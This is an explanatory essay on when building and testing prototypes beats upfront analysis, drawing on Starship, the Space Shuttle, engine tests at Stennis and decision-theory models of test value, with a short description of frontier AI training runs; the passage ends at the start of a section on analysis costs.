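# When building and breaking prototypes beats upfront engineering analysis, and what carries over to frontier AI training

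## Two ways to find out whether a design works

Engineers can find out whether a new machine will work in two ways. They can calculate its loads, temperatures and flows, have colleagues check the results, and correct the design until nobody finds another fault. Or they can build the machine, run it, and correct whatever breaks. Carissa Bryce Christensen, who heads the analytics firm BryceTech, described the choice in much these terms after SpaceX lost its first complete Starship rocket on a test flight in April 2023, and called SpaceX's programme "very hardware-intensive" (Michigan Public, *Why SpaceX staff cheered when the Starship rocket exploded*, 2023). Companies that train the largest AI models face a similar choice. One attempt can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and theory predicts some properties of the resulting model well and others hardly at all.

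### The terms

A prototype, or test article, is a version of the product that engineers build to test, and perhaps destroy, rather than to sell or use. In *An Analysis of Rocket Propulsion Testing Costs*, Ramirez and Rahman divide the work of NASA's engine-testing centre in Mississippi into production tests, which certify and accept engines, and developmental tests, which evaluate prototypes. A failed production test usually means that one engine was badly built, while a failed developmental test may mean that every engine built to that design would fail.

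Upfront analysis is the calculation, simulation and review that engineers do to find faults before they build anything full-size. In a simulation, a computer steps a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings through time. Upfront analysis overlaps with testing. A car maker can crash a physical prototype, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or crash a computer model of the car, which costs little once the model is built. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) treats both as tests and separates them by fidelity, meaning how reliably a test's result matches what the real product would do in real use. Fidelity is a number *f* between 0 and 1, and a test gives the right verdict with probability (1 + *f*)/2, so a test with *f* = 0 is no better than a coin toss and one with *f* = 1 is always right. A small model in a wind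 tunnel falls somewhere in between, and so does a full-size prototype if the engineers run it under the wrong conditions.

In a test to failure, engineers load or run a part until it breaks, to learn where and how it fails. A test that stops at the required load shows only that the part can carry that load, not how much strength it has to spare.

Hardware-rich development means building many cheap test articles and expecting to lose some of them. The term comes from the people who do it. On 5 April 2017, Rob Meyerson, then president of the rocket company Blue Origin, told reporters that the company wanted to enter the test programme of its BE-4 engine "hardware-rich", with two test stands, one engine already on a stand and two more about to ship. On 13 May the company lost a powerpack, the assembly of pumps that feeds the engine, in a test. It announced the loss on Twitter the next day and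 said this was why it always set up its programmes to be hardware-rich. SpaceNews (2017) reported both remarks. Older uses of the term may well exist, but *Tradeoffs Between Risk and Learning* credits Soviet rocket builders of the 1960s and 1970s with the same approach. Their record is mixed. The N1, the Soviet moon rocket, failed several times and never reached orbit (IEEE Spectrum, *Blue Origin's Next Rocket Engine*).

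### One programme run each way

SpaceX has developed Starship by flying it. The rocket has two stages, a booster named Super Heavy and a spacecraft on top, and the company means to recover and refly both. It began with "hoppers", early versions of the spacecraft alone, which rose under their own engines, glided back and relit the engines to land (BGR, *Why SpaceX Treats Its Rocket Launches Like Software Updates*). The first flight of both stages together, in April 2023, ended in an explosion after about four minutes. In early 2025 the company lost the upper stage on the seventh, eighth and ninth flights, according to Moneywise (2026). Failures in testing have led to hundreds of design changes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. The third version of the vehicle first flew on 22 May 2026, and its engineering director, Charlie Cox, called it a "clean sheet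 design" that drew on the earlier tests (SpaceQ, *SpaceX details Starship V3 changes and hardware bottlenecks ahead of Flight 12*). Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, though one engine shut down early and cut the mission short (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). On the fifteenth flight, in November, the launch tower at the Texas base caught the returning spacecraft (Barker and Rains, *SpaceX completes historic 'catch' at Texas base after Starship returns to Earth*, 2026), but the booster did not make it back.

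With the Space Shuttle, by contrast, NASA had to settle nearly everything before the complete vehicle first flew, in April 1981, because that flight carried two astronauts to orbit and NASA had only one orbiter fit for space and no plan for losing it. Engineers did calculations and reviews, tested models in wind tunnels, fired the engines on stands and dropped an unpowered orbiter from a carrier aircraft to see how it glided. The flight returned safely but exposed errors in their predictions. During re-entry, the flap beneath the engines had to swing much further than expected to hold the orbiter at the correct angle. Other faults emerged when the Shuttle was in regular use, and by then the design was hard to change. Crews had to inspect and rebuild so much after every flight that a mission cost an estimated $450 million, according to IEEE Spectrum.

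The Shuttle reached orbit on its first attempt and Starship on its fourteenth, but that comparison alone makes the Shuttle look better than it should. Starship carried no crew, and SpaceX could build another one. NASA had a crew aboard and no spare vehicle, so it could not have run SpaceX's programme on any budget.

Both programmes combined upfront analysis with physical testing, as all real programmes do. The Shuttle's engineers ran many physical tests. For Starship, NASA engineers in California have tested a 1.2%-scale model of the third-version booster in a wind tunnel, at speeds around and above that of sound, to understand the forces on it during re-entry. Altium's *Systems Engineering at SpaceX* (2026) describes SpaceX as relying on prototypes in place of heavy upfront analysis, but also as using simulation to catch problems before it builds prototypes. The two descriptions are compatible,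 though Altium sells engineering software and so has a reason to stress the simulation.

The same holds for the BE-4 and Aerojet Rocketdyne's AR1, which competed in 2017 for a place on the Vulcan rocket of United Launch Alliance (ULA). The AR1 had just passed its critical design review, the formal check of a detailed design before full-scale manufacture. Days earlier, Aerojet had announced successful tests of a full-scale preburner, the small burner that drives the engine's pumps. Blue Origin says it used data from more than 100 combustion tests to refine the shape of the BE-4's injectors, the size of its chambers and its cooling. Engineers had to calculate initial shapes and sizes before they could refine them.

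### What decides the mix

A manager therefore rarely chooses only between analysis and testing. She has a design she is unsure about and must decide how to spend her next dollar and month on it. Loch and colleagues list three things that govern how to test: what a test costs, how much can be learned from one test for the next, and how quickly the result comes back. Their model starts from a given set of candidate designs and chooses how many to test at once. To decide between testing and more calculation, and to account for a product that a factory will build many times, a manager needs a slightly longer list of five quantities.

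The cost of a test article includes materials, labour, time on the stand and anything else the test may wreck. Aerospace Corporation's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2025) puts testing and test hardware among the major costs of past engine programmes. New manufacturing methods can reduce these costs. IEEE Spectrum reported that Blue Origin's engineers replaced some cast or forged parts, which took a year or more to obtain, with metal parts they printed in-house in a couple of months. Development can still be expensive. Starship's research and development spending was $3 billion in 2025 alone.

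Analysis delays building by months, and the money goes mostly to engineers' salaries and computing. Much of the work comes at the start, because a team has to create and check a simulation before it can get any answers from it. After that, each answer takes little extra work, as long as the question is within what the simulation covers. A team that changes its design radically every few months may never have a simulation it can reuse.

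The pace of testing, or cadence, is the number of tests a team completes in a given time, including the time it needs to understand each result. Starship's longest gap between flights ran from October 2025 to May 2026, while SpaceX prepared the third version. Spare hardware speeds up testing, because a team with another engine ready does not have to wait for a new one after an explosion. A program with spare hardware can still run late. According to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin encounters setback in BE-4 engine testing*, Blue Origin said in May 2017 that ground tests would qualify the BE-4 for flight by the end of that year if they went to plan. In July 2019 IEEE Spectrum still estimated that the engine was two years from its first flight.

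How much engineers can trust their calculations depends largely on how similar a design is to what they have built before. Tory Bruno, then ULA's chief executive, told Spaceflight Now that a new fuel, a new scale or a new thermodynamic cycle can each cause combustion instability, rough burning that can tear a large engine apart within seconds. The BE-4 changed all three. Bruno also said he had needed to tune every engine he had developed. The AR1 was to burn the same kerosene and liquid oxygen as the Russian engine it would replace, so its designers could draw on more past experience.

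The last quantity is what a team learns from manufacturing and reuse. John Horack, a professor of aerospace policy at Ohio State University, told IEEE Spectrum when asked about the BE-4 engine that the more engines a company makes, the lower the unit cost and the more flight data it collects. In Summit's *Running the Algorithm*, Kiko Dontchev, SpaceX's vice president of launch, blames the company's once slow pace of launches on having to build every rocket new. But if a company sets up production before it has settled the product, every later change to the rocket also forces a change to the factory, former SpaceX executive Hans Koenigsmann told The Standard.

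In all five, the team must be able to survive a failure and understand it. Survival covers the people nearby, the test site and the company's finances. Associated Press' *Blue Origin rocket explodes on the launch pad during an engine-firing test* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt when a New Glenn rocket exploded in Florida on 28 May 2026, during an engine test ahead of a satellite launch. A crew on the Moon would be more exposed. NASA's inspector general found gaps in the planned tests of some critical lander systems and noted that the agency has no means of rescuing a stranded crew, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). NASA therefore needs to learn how those systems fail before anyone lands.

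Understanding a failure takes instruments, data that survive the crash, and time. SpaceX, for example, has only partly explained the loss of the booster on Starship's fifteenth flight. According to the company's preliminary account, relayed in The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026), the engines ended the turn back towards the launch site early, after a low-fuel signal. The guidance system calculated that the booster could not reach the tower and steered it out over the Gulf, where the flight-termination system destroyed it. SpaceX knew this order of events within a day, but it did not yet know what had triggered the signal. Until it does, it cannot be sure what to change on the next booster.

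### What a frontier training run is

A frontier training run produces the weights of one of the most capable AI models of its day. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. This can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a person, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume from one if a machine fails or the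 training goes wrong. They evaluate a checkpoint or the finished model by giving it a set of tasks to measure what it can do and whether it behaves as they intend. Developers also train many smaller models before a large one, though researchers dispute how much they can learn about the next model from the failures of the last.

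## Working out what a test is worth before paying for it

A manager can use statistical decision theory to estimate how much a test will save her before she pays for it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes the problem as a game of four moves between a decision-maker and chance. The decision-maker chooses a test or no test, chance determines the result, she chooses a final action, and chance determines whether the state of the world suits that action.

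To play the game well, she needs a list of her possible actions, a list of the states the world might be in, and the cost of each action in each state. She also needs a probability for each state before any testing, which statisticians call the prior, and the probability of each test result in each state.

She then works backward from the end of the game. For each result she might see, she multiplies each state's prior by the chance that the state would produce that result, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem, and it gives her an updated belief, the posterior. She finds the best action under each posterior, weights its expected payoff by the probability of the result, and adds up the weighted payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this "averaging out and folding back".

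In one example, a firm can install a component in an electronic system as it is or adjust it by hand at extra expense. There is a 70% chance that the component is sound, meaning it needs no adjustment. The only available test gives a good reading for 70% of sound components and 20% of faulty ones, so the chance of a good reading is 55% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2). A good reading raises the chance that the component is sound to 89%, and a bad one lowers it to 47%. On a scale where higher is better, and with the test's price included, installing after a good reading scores 85 and adjusting after a bad one scores 65, for an expected score of 76. Adjusting every component without a test scores 82. The firm should skip the test, even though the reading would determine whether it adjusts the component, because the better choices do not make up for the test's price.

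The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision made now, minus the expected cost of the best decision made after seeing the test result. Subtracting the price of the test gives its net value. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), argued that probabilities alone cannot measure this value, since it also depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. Gains, losses and the price of the test therefore have to be in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how many dollars a manager would pay to avoid, say, a serious administrative headache, and the same question can put a dollar value on a lost month.

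### Why some tests are worth nothing, and what caps the rest

Write *C*(*a*) for the cost of action *a*, *z* for a test result and *P*(*z*) for its probability. The value of the test is

*V* = min over *a* of E[*C*(*a*)] − Σ *P*(*z*) · min over *a* of E[*C*(*a*) | *z*],

where E is an expected value and the sum runs over all the results. Take any single action, such as a redesign. Some results will make it look dearer than before and others cheaper, but across all the results its expected cost averages back to what it was at the start, because the posteriors average back to the prior. So if the same action comes out cheapest after every possible result, the two halves of the formula are equal and *V* is zero. If at least one result would make a different action cheaper, the team saves money whenever that result turns up, and *V* is positive.

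It follows that a free test can never do harm, as long as testing leaves the machine and the team's options unchanged. But a team that wrecks its only prototype, or misses a launch window while waiting for data, has lost an option and may end up worse off despite what it learned.

No test is worth more than one that is always right. A team with a perfect test would always take the cheapest action for the actual state of the world, while a team with a fallible test will sometimes take a more expensive one. A manager can therefore turn down a prototype that costs more than perfect information is worth, without asking how good the prototype is.

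In *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (2024), Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed apply this to defence procurement. All three work at Metron, an American company developing a tool of this kind, called Dynamo, for the Pentagon's testing office. They imagine a weapon system that costs $400 million to build and is equally likely to be good, and worth $1 billion, or bad, and worth nothing. Accepting it untested has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that shows for certain whether the system is good raises that to $280 million, because the buyer then builds only a good system. The test would be worth buying at any price below $200 million.

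If the Pentagon will accept the system whatever happens, the same test is worth nothing, and a buyer following the Dynamo method would usually stop testing at once. Ferry and colleagues find that testing is most valuable where a little more evidence would change the decision. They show this with a simple system that either hits or misses its target, which the buyer can accept, send back for improvement or reject. Testing is worthwhile near the boundaries between those choices, and the region where it is worthwhile widens as each trial gets cheaper.

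They also identify two ways of testing too much. Officials who care only about compliance keep testing a system whose performance they already know to within a narrow range, because that range includes the required figure. Analysts who care only about precision keep measuring a system whose performance is still uncertain, even though every plausible value is on the same side of the requirement.

One trial may be unable to change a decision that ten trials could change. Ferry and colleagues find that it can be right to continue even when the next trial would not be worth running on its own, so a manager has to apply the rule about worthless tests to the whole series she might run.

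### A worked example

Suppose a team has a finished design with a 40% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaw appears after the team commits to the design, it costs $500 million. If the team finds the flaw before committing, the repair costs $50 million, but the team can't make that repair without knowing which part to change. It can also redesign cautiously without testing, which costs $120 million and removes the flaw if there is one.

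Without a test, committing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 500 = 200. The cautious redesign costs 120, so it is the best choice. A test is worth running only if it brings the expected total cost, including the test itself, below 120.

With perfect information, the team would pay 50 for a targeted repair in the 40% of cases where the design is flawed and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 20. Perfect information is worth 120 − 20 = 100, and no test of this design can be worth more. Raiffa and Schlaifer's opportunity loss, the gap between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost, gives the same figure. If the design is sound, the cautious redesign wastes 120, which contributes 60% of 120, or 72. If it is flawed, the redesign costs 70 more than a targeted repair, which contributes 40% of 70, or 28.

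Suppose the team can build a prototype for 40 that exposes 95% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. With probability 0.38 it exposes the flaw, and the team pays 50. With probability 0.62 it reveals nothing, and the chance of a flaw drops to 0.02/0.62, or about 3%. The team then commits, because the expected cost of about 16 is below the 120 for a redesign. Before the prototype's price, the overall expected cost is 0.38 × 50 + 0.02 × 500 = 29. The prototype is therefore worth 120 − 29 = 91, or 51 after subtracting its price.

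The alternative is an analysis that costs 10 and finds 60% of flaws, again with no false alarms. It finds the flaw with probability 0.24. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is still 0.16/0.76, or 21%, so committing has an expected cost of 105, slightly less than redesigning. The overall expected cost is 0.24 × 50 + 0.16 × 500 = 92, so the analysis is worth 28, or 18 after subtracting its cost.

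| Choice | Price of test | Expected cost after it | Total | Saving against redesigning blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 0 | 200 | 200 | −80 |
| Redesign blind | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Analysis, then decide | 10 | 92 | 102 | 18 |
| Prototype, then decide | 40 | 29 | 69 | 51 |
| Perfect information, if it were free | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

False alarms would lower the prototype's value only slightly, from 91 to 89.5, if it also made 5% of sound designs look faulty (a fidelity of 0.9 on the scale that Loch and colleagues use) and each false alarm wasted 50.

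### What flips the answer

The prototype beats the analysis by 33 with these numbers, and it is easy to calculate how much each one would have to change to eliminate that lead.

The prototype is worth 91 before its cost, and the analysis is worth 18 after its cost, so the prototype is the better choice only if it costs less than 73. That cost has to include the risk that the test itself does great harm.

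The quality of the analysis matters more. Each extra percentage point of flaws it finds adds 1.8 to its value. Its net value equals the prototype's, 51, when it finds 78% of them, and rises to 72 when it finds 90%. A team that has flown ten similar designs may well have an analysis that good, but a team with a new fuel and a new engine cycle probably does not.

A higher cost of late failure, by contrast, favors prototyping, because the prototype lets through 2 flaws in every 100 designs and the analysis lets through 16. If a late flaw cost less than about 264, the analysis would be the better choice. If it cost 1,000, committing would be too risky even after a clean analysis, so the team would redesign anyway. The analysis would then be worth only 17, all of it from the cases where it found the flaw and saved a full redesign.

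The best choice also depends on the assumed 40% chance of a flaw. If the chance is below about 4%, the team should commit without either test. The analysis is the better choice between 4% and 19%, the prototype between 19% and 79%, and the analysis again above 79%. Above 79%, the team already expects to change the design, so a test helps only by locating the flaw, which cuts the repair cost from 120 to 50. The analysis does most of that job at a quarter of the prototype's price.

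A small change to the example makes the test worthless. Suppose that finding the flaw did not make it cheaper to fix, so that every repair cost 120, and that the analysis found only half of all flaws. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw would be 25%, and committing would have an expected cost of 125, more than the 120 for redesigning. The team would therefore redesign whatever the result, so it should pay nothing for the analysis, even though it would learn something true about the design.

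### Analysis first, prototype second

A team can run the analysis first, repair any flaw it finds, and build the prototype only if it finds none.

The analysis costs 10 and finds the flaw with probability 0.24, which adds an average of 12 in repairs. In the other 76% of cases the team builds the prototype, which adds 30.4 when averaged over all cases. At that point 16 of every 100 designs are still flawed. The prototype exposes 95% of those flaws, which adds 7.6 in repairs and leaves 4 in expected late failures. The total is 64, against 69 for the prototype alone. Even after a clean analysis, the prototype is worth 90, well above its price of 40.

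Running the analysis after a prototype has come through without trouble isn't worthwhile. By then the chance of a flaw is about 3%, so the analysis would save about 9 on average but cost 10.

The gain of 5 from going in the right order assumes that the prototype catches the flaws the analysis missed as reliably as it catches flaws in general. But those flaws may be harder for the prototype to catch too. In the worst case, the analysis also misses every flaw that the prototype misses, and the total is 69.4, slightly worse than going straight to the prototype. The team recovers most of the cost of the analysis by building fewer prototypes, but whether it comes out ahead depends on whether the two methods miss different flaws.

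### Hakansson's missile

Real programmes have many parts and many chances to test them. Hakansson (1967) studied this case in *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development*, a memorandum that the American research institute RAND prepared for the US Air Force. He wanted to determine which test, if any, a project director should run next, and what she should redesign once she had the result. She cannot write the whole plan in advance, because the best next step depends on the results so far.

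Hakansson begins with the last stage, when the team fires the complete system. If it works, development is over. If it fails, the engineers take out one part, test it alone, redesign it if necessary, put it back and try the whole system again. They should test the parts in rising order of *pB*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a part works and *B* is the cost of removing, testing and replacing it. This puts parts that are cheap to check and likely to be at fault first. The last part is an exception to this rule, because if every other part works and the system still fails, the last one must be at fault and needs no test. Leaving a part with a very expensive test until the end can therefore save money.

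He then considers the case where a failed test destroys the article. The ordering rule keeps the same form, but the cost of building a duplicate part replaces the cost of removing the part, because nothing is left to take apart. Every further firing of the system also requires paying for a new system. Raiffa and Schlaifer had made the same point about factory inspection, where the cost of a destructive sample includes making the good items it uses up.

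After calculating the expected cost of the last stage, Hakansson works out how each possible test in the stage before would change it. An early test is less reliable than the final firing, so the team uses the result to update its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and recalculates the expected cost. Running no test is always one of the options. With more stages, the calculation works backward one stage at a time to the present.

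His example is a missile with a guidance system and a propulsion system. In unnamed units, firing the missile costs 1 and replacing it costs 7. Before assembly, the team can spin the guidance system in a centrifuge for 0.1, run it on a rocket sled for 2, or fire the engine on a static stand for 1. None of these tests is very good at telling working systems from faulty ones. A propulsion system that would not work in the missile passes the static firing 45% of the time. Which tests to buy depends heavily on how confident the team already is.

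| Chance that guidance works | Chance that propulsion works | Expected cost with no early test | Best early tests | Expected cost with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 28.75 | Centrifuge, sled and static firing | 20.63 |
| 50% | 95% | 17.72 | Centrifuge and sled | 11.06 |
| 90% | 70% | 12.85 | Centrifuge and static firing | 10.42 |
| 95% | 95% | about 4.1 | Centrifuge | 3.61 |

Running no early test is the team's worst option when guidance and propulsion each have a 50% chance of working, but it is close to the best when each has a 95% chance. The sled test alone saves money when guidance has a 50% chance of working. When guidance has a 90% chance and propulsion has a 70% chance, the same test raises the expected cost to 13.76, more than with no test.

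In the model, the better repair can be one that a cautious engineer might not choose. Suppose the propulsion system passes its static firing but the guidance system fails the centrifuge test outright. Redesigning the guidance system to pass at high speed costs 8, while redesigning it to pass at medium speed costs 3. In the 90% and 70% case, the cheaper redesign gives the lower expected cost, 14.56 against 14.93, even though it sends a less reliable guidance system to the final firing.

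Hakansson treats multistage rockets separately. If the first stage fails, the engineers learn nothing about the second, so he has them settle the subsystems in the order they operate, whatever their costs. Anyone estimating the value of a test flight should therefore multiply the value of what they could learn about the upper stage by the chance that the lower stage carries it far enough to be tested.

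Hakansson's model makes several simplifying assumptions. It sets the cost of delay to zero, though he notes that this cost probably rises steeply in a crash programme, and it matters a great deal to a team deciding how many tests to run and how fast. The model also assumes that parts fail independently, which is doubtful in a rocket, where one engine's vibration can break a neighbouring engine's plumbing. Finally, it treats the final test as infallible.

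Half a century later, Ferry and colleagues list mainly organisational obstacles to using such a method. Test organisations plan their events long in advance and cannot pick the next trial on the spot. They also save little by cancelling trials they have already booked. The people who would have to put a dollar value on each outcome often do not want to, because doing so exposes hidden assumptions. Looking many trials ahead also requires valuing every state of knowledge that could follow every other, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. In 2024 Dynamo was still a research prototype, so there was no record yet of whether it saved money.

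### Where the probabilities come from

Every result in this section depends on probability estimates like the 40%. Hakansson admits that these must be subjective, because in development there is "no directly applicable experience to fall back on". But he argues, following the economist Roland McKean, that a manager who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. In the worked example, a manager who commits without either test is acting as though the chance of a flaw were below 4%. If that seems too low to her, her decision doesn't match her own view of the risk.

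Ferry and colleagues argue that testers always know something beforehand, and so reject the opposite objection, that testers should assume they know nothing to avoid biasing the result. They point out that a tester who really knew nothing about a weapon's accuracy would not know whether it usually missed by less than the width of the solar system.

Rough estimates are often good enough. The prototype beats the analysis whenever the chance of a flaw is between 19% and 79%, so two engineers who put it at 30% and 60% can build the prototype without settling their disagreement. They do need to settle it if one of them thinks the chance is 10%. Likewise, they don't need to know exactly what share of flaws the analysis finds if they are sure it is less than three quarters.

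A failure that nobody has imagined is a harder problem. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method starts from the states that the decision-maker believes possible, so a state she leaves out adds nothing to any sum, however large the loss it causes. They acknowledge that a person has to draw up the initial lists by judgement, and checking the arithmetic cannot reveal a missing item.

The omission does not affect all tests equally. An analysis can find only the faults someone thought to include in it, while a prototype can also reveal faults caused by physics that nobody included. Suppose, for illustration, that the design has a further 10% chance of a flaw nobody has thought of, with the same costs of 500 late and 50 early. The blind redesign would not remove it and the analysis would never find it, but the prototype would expose it 80% of the time. This adds 0.08 × 450 = 36 to the prototype's value,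 raising its net value from 51 to 87, which is more than the 72 for the analysis that finds 90% of the known flaws.

That 10% is invented, and a real team has no good way to improve on it, because a flaw it can describe well enough to estimate its probability is no longer unimagined. The team can instead ask how likely an unimagined flaw would have to be to change its choice. With the 90% analysis available, a chance of about 6% would be enough, which engineers who have been surprised on each of their last three designs should find easy to believe. A prototype can also miss flaws. For example, a test that runs once will not reveal a crack that opens on the hundredth flight.

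## Counting the full cost of prototypes and of analysis

The worked example used invented prices of 40 for the prototype and 10 for the analysis. A real team has to work out its own prices, and it can easily get them wrong. Counting only the materials and labour in the test article makes testing look cheaper than it is, while dividing everything the programme has ever spent by the number of tests so far makes it look far more expensive. The calculation should use the marginal cost, which is the money the team will spend only if it runs one more test. That excludes last year's spending on the launch pad. It also excludes salaries, except for any extra weeks the test adds to the programme.

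### Engine tests at Stennis

The gap between marginal and average cost is easiest to see in tests of engine parts, because Ramirez and Rahman reconstructed monthly accounts for such tests at NASA's Stennis centre in Mississippi. One project tested a thrust chamber, the part of an engine where the propellants burn, built for about 75,000 pounds of thrust. The customer signed the agreement in May 2001, and the engineers ran all five tests in September 2002, firing the chamber for a total of 31.9 seconds. The centre spent $3.34 million, an average of $667,000 per test.

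In September, however, when the engineers ran the tests, the project cost only $218,000, or about $44,000 per test, about a fifteenth of the overall average. The project had spent between 80% and 90% of its money before the first firing, on designing special equipment, fitting it to the stand and rehearsing the test.

For a customer deciding whether to test at all, the relevant cost is the $3.34 million, but once the stand is ready, it is the $44,000 for each additional test. This customer had planned ten tests and stopped after five because those had met every essential objective. At September's rate, the other five would have cost about $220,000, so cancelling them saved only about 6% of the full bill.

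Other projects at Stennis had very different averages:

| Test article | Cost at the site ($ thousand) | Tests | Average per test ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hydrogen peroxide gas generators | 544 | 418 | 1.3 |
| Thrust chamber, 75,000 pounds | 3,336 | 5 | 667 |
| Hydrogen pump for a 250,000-pound engine | 5,424 | 16 | 339 |
| Complete stage, 650,000 pounds | 10,698 | 9 | 1,189 |
| Production engine, 650,000 pounds | 81,471 | 134 | 608 |

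Size and complexity explain much of the spread. The gas generators were so small and simple that the engineers could fire them several times a day. A liquid hydrogen pump is dangerous to run by itself because it takes in a very cold liquid at low pressure and pushes it out at high pressure. The engineers have to control every start and shutdown closely.

The pump also shows why a team should count results rather than attempts. The engineers needed 16 attempts to get six usable measurements, so each usable measurement cost about $0.9 million. They had no spare pump and a schedule to keep, and the customer decided that six measurements were enough to move on to the next, larger assembly.

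The budget for testing the production engine at Stennis to certify it for flight was about $20 million a year. Engineers ran 72 tests in 2001 and 16 in 2003. If the budget was $20 million in both years, each test cost $0.28 million in 2001 and $1.25 million in 2003, for the same engine on the same stand. Most of the money paid for keeping the stand and its crew available, so the cost per test was lower in a year with more tests.

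All these figures are too low, because they leave out the test article and the customer's own engineers. A chamber taken from an older engine, as in the 2002 tests, may be cheap, but a test article for a new engine may cost more than everything else. On the other hand, Ramirez and Rahman note that each project leaves the site better equipped for the next, so a customer who pays to refurbish a stand is partly paying for later customers' tests.

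### Starship's accounts

SpaceX had to publish spending figures for Starship when it sold shares to the public in 2026. By May of that year it had spent more than $15 billion on the rocket, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement it filed with the American securities regulator, shows how much its space business spent on research and development in each period. Nearly all of that money went to Starship, though one passage in the filing attributes the whole sum to Starship and another includes some work on the Falcon rockets.

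Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports three failures in a row in 2025, then flights in August and October, for a total of five flights.

| Period | Research and development ($ million) | Flights | Average per flight ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,835 | 4 | 459 |
| 2025 | 3,004 | 5 | 601 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 526 | 2 | 263 |
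| First quarter of 2026 | 930 | 0 | none |

The two quarters show that an average over a short period can mean little. SpaceX spent 77% more in the quarter without a flight than in the quarter with two. Even its test and launch costs rose, by $62 million. It was building the third version of the rocket and new production and launch facilities. SpaceX expenses most Starship costs when it spends the money, but it expenses Raptor engines only when it uses them in a test flight. The $930 million therefore includes work on vehicles that would fly months later, but not their engines.

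Comparing one year with the next doesn't give the cost of a flight either. SpaceX made five flights in 2025, one more than in 2024, and spent $1.17 billion more, but most of the extra money bought factories, tooling and vehicles for later years. Production costs accounted for $779 million of the rise, launch costs for $218 million and engineering for $185 million, with a small saving elsewhere.

Research and development is also only part of the cost. The space business made capital investments of $3.8 billion in 2025, which the filing does not divide between Starship and the Falcon rockets. If all of it had gone to Starship, the 2025 average would rise from $601 million to nearly $1.4 billion per flight.

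Capital investment may also explain the size of the total, which is about $15 billion. Payload's *Rocket Development Costs by Vehicle* (2024) put Starship's research and development at more than $5 billion by then, and quoted Elon Musk as saying that the programme could cost up to $10 billion. Adding everything SpaceX reported from the start of 2024 to March 2026 brings Payload's figure to about $11 billion. The remaining $4 billion or so probably went on launch pads and factories, unless Payload's figure was much too low. Either way, the programme had cost about 50% more than Musk's upper figure before the rocket reached orbit.

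### The price of one more flight

Outside estimates from before the third version of Starship put the cost of building a complete vehicle, booster and spacecraft together, at about $90 million, roughly a seventh of the 2025 average. A manager deciding whether to fly one more needs a figure somewhere between the two.

The $90 million is too low because it covers only the vehicle. According to The Standard, each launch also burns the equivalent of 244 tanker trucks of natural gas and uses about a million gallons of water to damp the noise. People have to prepare and track the vehicle, clear up afterwards and study the data. The flight may also damage the launch site, and if the vehicle explodes on the ground, as New Glenn did in May 2026, the company may lose the use of its pad for a long time. SpaceX records some losses of this kind as impairments, separately from research and development,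 so anyone who looks only at research and development will miss them.

The $601 million is too high because SpaceX would have spent most of it anyway. It includes salaries for people designing the next version, tooling that will be used for years, and a share of company overhead.

Suppose each flight in 2025 used up a $90 million vehicle and the other $2.55 billion kept the programme going for the year, at about $213 million a month. The cost of one more flight then also depends on how long it delays the rest of the programme.

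| Delay that the extra flight causes | Vehicle ($ million) | Cost of the delay ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Two weeks | 90 | 98 | 188 |
| One month | 90 | 213 | 303 |
| 2.4 months | 90 | 511 | 601 |

The last row gives the average exactly because 2.4 months was the average interval between flights in a year with five of them. So the average is the right price only if the extra flight delays the rest of the programme by a whole interval. That can happen. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) dates the thirteenth flight to 24 July 2026, nine weeks after the twelfth, so a team that could do nothing else until one more flight had flown would wait about that long. But a company with spare vehicles, whose designers can work on other things while the launch crew prepares, might lose only days.

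The calculation is rough in both directions. It treats building work as a running cost, although a new pad does not cost more because a flight slips by a month. It also leaves out what the company could have earned with a finished rocket. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* lists first the risk that a delay to Starship would hold up its next satellites, its mobile-phone service and its plans for AI computing in orbit. Companies have to list their risks when they sell shares, so the warning alone doesn't show how large the loss would be. The satellites give a better idea. According to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*, Starship's first paid mission launched 26 of the new Starlink satellites, which SpaceX said add about ten times the data capacity of those that Falcon 9 carries. Each month without Starship, SpaceX had to expand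 its most profitable business with the older satellites.

Once test flights carry satellites, they can recover part of their cost. A flight that would have cost $300 million as a pure test might have a much lower net cost if it also delivers satellites the company needs in orbit. If the rocket fails, the company loses the satellites too, so the saving depends on the chance of success.

SpaceX's published accounts will soon be less useful for this purpose. The company expects to record most Starship costs as assets once the rocket is in commercial service and spread them over later years. Its reported research and development spending will then fall, even if a Starship costs as much to build and fly as before.

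### What analysis costs

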